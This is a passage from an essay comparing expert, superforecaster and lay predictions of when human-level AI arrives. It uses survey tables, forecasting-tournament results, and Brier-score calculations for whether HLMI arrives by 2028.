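The comparison between experts and non-experts had a worse problem. Katja Grace, who also led the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Grace (2016) wrote in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a date. An AI researcher who supported a prediction with a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while someone outside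 the field who relied on experts' opinions counted as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people in an edited version of the database by the work they did. The table gives the paper's median dates for predictions made since 2000, along with percentages that Armstrong calculated for Grace after the error was found.

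| Who made the prediction | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

In the database, people outside AI who weren't futurists expected human-level AI half a century later than mainstream AI researchers did. Walsh and GovAI found the reverse a few years later. The most likely reason is that they surveyed people who might never have thought about the question, whereas people in the database had chosen to publish an opinion, and an outsider who does so may well be a sceptic. The samples are also small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

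The corrected figures mean that Armstrong and Sotala had not shown experts to be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but they don't show that experts are good at it. Their argument about missing feedback still holds, as does their observation that experts' dates are often fifty years apart, which means that most of the dates must be badly wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) makes the same point but adds that the middle of a wide spread can still be informative. It rates predictions about AI as less reliable than many other kinds, though still potentially useful.

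It also identified a bias in the experts' dates. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to go into the field, which probably makes the median expert's date earlier by up to a few decades. If that was the only bias in the experts' 2017 and 2018 forecasts, their dates were too early, and the public's even earlier dates were further off. Since then, however, the researchers have moved their own dates earlier.

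### How researchers' own dates have moved

Grace and colleagues have asked machine-learning researchers the same question in three surveys, each defining HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Wait for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years |

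The date by which surveyed researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved by one year in the first six years and by 13 years in the next fifteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those fifteen months. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in the earlier surveys, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

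The 14-year difference between 2061 and 2047 understates how much the researchers changed their minds. In 2016, they gave HLMI roughly an 8% chance of arriving in the seven years to 2023. If they had learned nothing in those years except that HLMI had not arrived, they should have dropped that 8% and taken the midpoint of the remaining 92%, which is where the old curve reaches 8 + 46 = 54%. The curve was rising by about one percentage point a year, so their new date should have been around 2065. What they saw of AI in those seven years therefore brought their date forward by about 18 years.

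This revision took researchers much of the way towards the lay forecasts. Their new date of 2047 is eight years later than the 2039 of Walsh's readers, down from 22 years, and 21 years later than GovAI's 2026, down from 35 years. The revision is the best evidence that the experts of 2016 set their dates too late, because it came from researchers in the same field who had seen what happened next. But they were still guessing about the future, and they may have overreacted to ChatGPT, which was less than a year old when they answered in October 2023.

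Of 18 narrower tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their forecasts earlier for three and later for 15. The design of the survey produces some of the shift to later dates, so the shift is weaker evidence than it seems that the experts of 2016 were too optimistic about individual tasks. Grace and colleagues kept every task in the questionnaire even if AI could already do it, and respondents could only name dates from the present onwards. If researchers in 2016 had correctly expected a task to become possible in 2020, respondents in 2023 still could not give a date before 2023, and the forecast would appear to have slipped by three years.

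The job forecasts have less of this problem, since nobody thinks a machine could already replace surgeons. In 2023 researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for automating the work of surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers, but an earlier date for AI research, the only one of the four jobs that people do entirely at a computer. The forecasts for the other three jobs thus moved away from the public's expectations, while the forecast for HLMI moved towards them.

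### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers can't score the dates for human-level AI, but they can score forecasts of nearer events. The largest such exercise so far is a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to do:

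| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four outcomes, the superforecasters more so. The experts also thought each outcome less likely than not, but they gave each a much higher probability than the superforecasters did.

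Over all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were too optimistic about technologies other than AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also forecast that 60 times as much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air as actually was, and superforecasters forecast 32 times as much. The experts' better forecasts about AI may therefore reflect optimism about technology in general rather than a better understanding of AI.

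A sample of educated members of the public also answered the tournament's questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This is the best available evidence for trusting experts over lay people, but the score covers bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI. Little changed on many of these subjects, and a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters. Lay people who expected dramatic change everywhere would have scored badly on those questions but might still have beaten the experts on AI. The institute's summary doesn't give the public's score on the AI questions alone.

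A good short-range record doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe, either. In the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI found something similar for HLMI dates when it helped score 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who had forecast AI progress during 2025. The half who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than the half who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance.

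Those 421 people were among the most enthusiastic forecasters anyone has surveyed, and they predicted AI's results on technical tests well. Their median forecast for the best AI score on the FrontierMath problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But even people who expected human-level AI within five years underestimated how fast customers would start paying for AI. The group expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion.

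The same FrontierMath result gives an early reading on LEAP, whose median forecasts for the end of 2030 were 75% among experts and 50% among the public, up from a record of 19%. If 40.7% is comparable with LEAP's starting figure, the score had covered about 70% of the public's expected five-year rise by the end of 2025, and nearly 40% of the experts'. (The two surveys started from slightly different measurements, so this is approximate.)

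The experts were very probably closer on LEAP's software question too, though the two groups' forecasts were only 24 minutes apart. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the public predicted 3 hours. METR's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May had already passed the public's figure, and a record can't fall. The stronger models released since May have very probably added the 18 minutes needed to reach the experts' median.

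### A Millennium Prize Problem in 2026

Neither group came close on LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy and colleagues asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the six problems still open in 2025. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem settled the question in September 2026.

This happened about a year after the survey. The median expert had given it a 10% chance of happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and a quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2027 at 3% or less. The public gave similar answers at every date, so both groups underestimated how soon it would happen, and this question doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

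Experts who gave low probabilities usually argued that such problems need deep new ideas and that AI could only recombine what it had learned. One, a mathematician, wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". In this case, knowing the obstacles made their forecasts less accurate. Those who gave high probabilities often relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The company was working on Navier–Stokes. These forecasters were right that AI would solve that problem, but wrong about which company would do it. Sceptics who dismissed such remarks as advertising made worse forecasts.

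Some of the low forecasts reflected the prize's rules rather than views about AI. Many experts noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in print before awarding the prize. An expert who thought the question required an award could sensibly give a forecast near zero for 2027, even while expecting a solution the next day.

Other forecasters' predictions were no earlier. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, solving a Millennium Prize Problem was one of the few tasks that AI researchers thought AI had less than an even chance of doing within ten years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 forecasters answered, though, and the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which takes time.

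In nearly all these results, the group that expected faster progress in AI was closer to the truth. This favours LEAP's experts over its public and the tournament's experts over its superforecasters, but it counts against the experts of 2016 and 2017, who were then the group expecting slower progress. Human-level AI also has to do physical work, such as cooking and construction, but all of these results involved tasks done on a computer. Most were in mathematics or programming, where AI can be trained on problems whose answers are easy to check.

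### The public's date of 2026

The date GovAI reported for the public's forecast has now arrived, so we can test the forecast by checking whether machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

This is a low bar for office work. The median human can't write a computer program, translate a contract or draft a tax appeal, and AI can do all three. AI still falls short on reliability and on long or awkward jobs. METR's May 2026 figure of about three hours is for an 80% success rate, so the model failed at one in five tasks of that length. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document, was 72.6%. The models have improved since, and someone could reasonably argue that they now meet the public's definition for most desk work.

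Cooking, cleaning, nursing, building and repairing make up far more than a tenth of the economy, so a machine that could do only desk jobs, even perfectly, could not do "almost all" tasks. As of December 2026, robots can do some of this work in factories and trials, and cars can drive themselves in some cities, but no robot can fix a boiler in an unfamiliar house.

The experts saw this obstacle more clearly than the public did. In 2025 LEAP asked both groups to predict what share of its expert panel would still consider each of several weaknesses a serious limitation of AI in 2030. The experts' median prediction for embodiment, AI's ability to act in the physical world, was 50%. The public's medians for all the weaknesses were between 25% and 35%, so people may have had no particular view about which would be hardest to overcome. A roboticist on the panel doubted that progress in the physical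 world would be quick "regardless of how good the brain is", because of problems such as sensors and communication delays. Walsh trusted experts for this sort of knowledge, and it seems to have helped them here.

Human-level AI had not arrived by the date at which the public gave it an even chance, but this doesn't refute the forecast. A 50% chance that it arrives by 2026 also means a 50% chance that it arrives later or never, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will see about half of such dates pass without the event.

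It does count against the public a little. A straight line between the two published points of the 2016 researchers' curve, 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2061, gives them an 11% chance of HLMI by 2026. They therefore gave 89% to what actually happened, and the public gave it 50%. If a person had trusted the two forecasts equally beforehand, the weight on the researchers' forecast should now be

$$\frac{0.89}{0.89+0.50} \approx 0.64$$

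and the weight on the public's 0.36. That is a modest shift for eight years of waiting. It would take several more such misses to settle the matter, and the public has made only this one.

### Scoring "HLMI by 2028"

The next date on which the two forecasts can be compared is 2028, for which the public gave a 54% chance. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

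$$B = (p-o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident mistake scores 1. The same straight line puts the 2016 researchers' probability of HLMI by 2028 at about 13%. If HLMI arrives by then, the public's forecast scores $(0.54-1)^2$, or 0.21, and the researchers' forecast scores $(0.13-1)^2$, or 0.76.

| Forecast | HLMI by 2028 | No HLMI by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
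| Researchers in 2016, 13% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Anyone who says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The public would score better by 0.55 in the first case, and the researchers by 0.27 in the second. The researchers could lose by more because their forecast is further from 50%. The public's forecast of 54% is so close to even odds that its score would be similar in either case.

When forecasts are scored by squared error, the public's forecast has the better expected score if the probability of HLMI by 2028 is above 33.5%. This threshold is always halfway between the two forecasts.

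Both groups could also score well, because the researchers' definition was stricter. If machines meet the public's definition by 2028 but not the researchers', the public scores 0.21 and the researchers 0.02. This difference would not help the researchers surveyed in 2019, whose definition was close to the public's. They put the chance of HLMI by 2030 at only 5%, so its arrival by 2028 would give them a score of at least 0.90.

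These are scores for group averages, and they flatter the individuals. The average of everyone's own Brier scores equals the score of the average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2 = (\bar p-o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Based on GovAI's published counts, the last term is about 0.08, so the individual respondents will average 0.29 if HLMI arrives by 2028 and 0.37 if it doesn't. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a person would get by saying 50% without thinking. This is a good argument that lay people, at least as individuals, have no skill at this question. The researchers also disagreed widely, so their average score will be worse than the table suggests too.

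The public is now less likely to win this comparison, because most of its 54% was for years that have passed. Its curve reached 50% in 2026, which leaves about 4 points for the next two years. Someone who shared that curve in 2018, and has since learned only that HLMI hasn't arrived, would now give it a chance of 4 in 50, or 8%, of arriving by 2028. That is well below the 33.5% at which the public's forecast starts to look better. Anyone who still thinks the public will be right about 2028 has to rely on what AI has done since the survey, such as its recent work in mathematics and software, and expect robots to catch up within two years.
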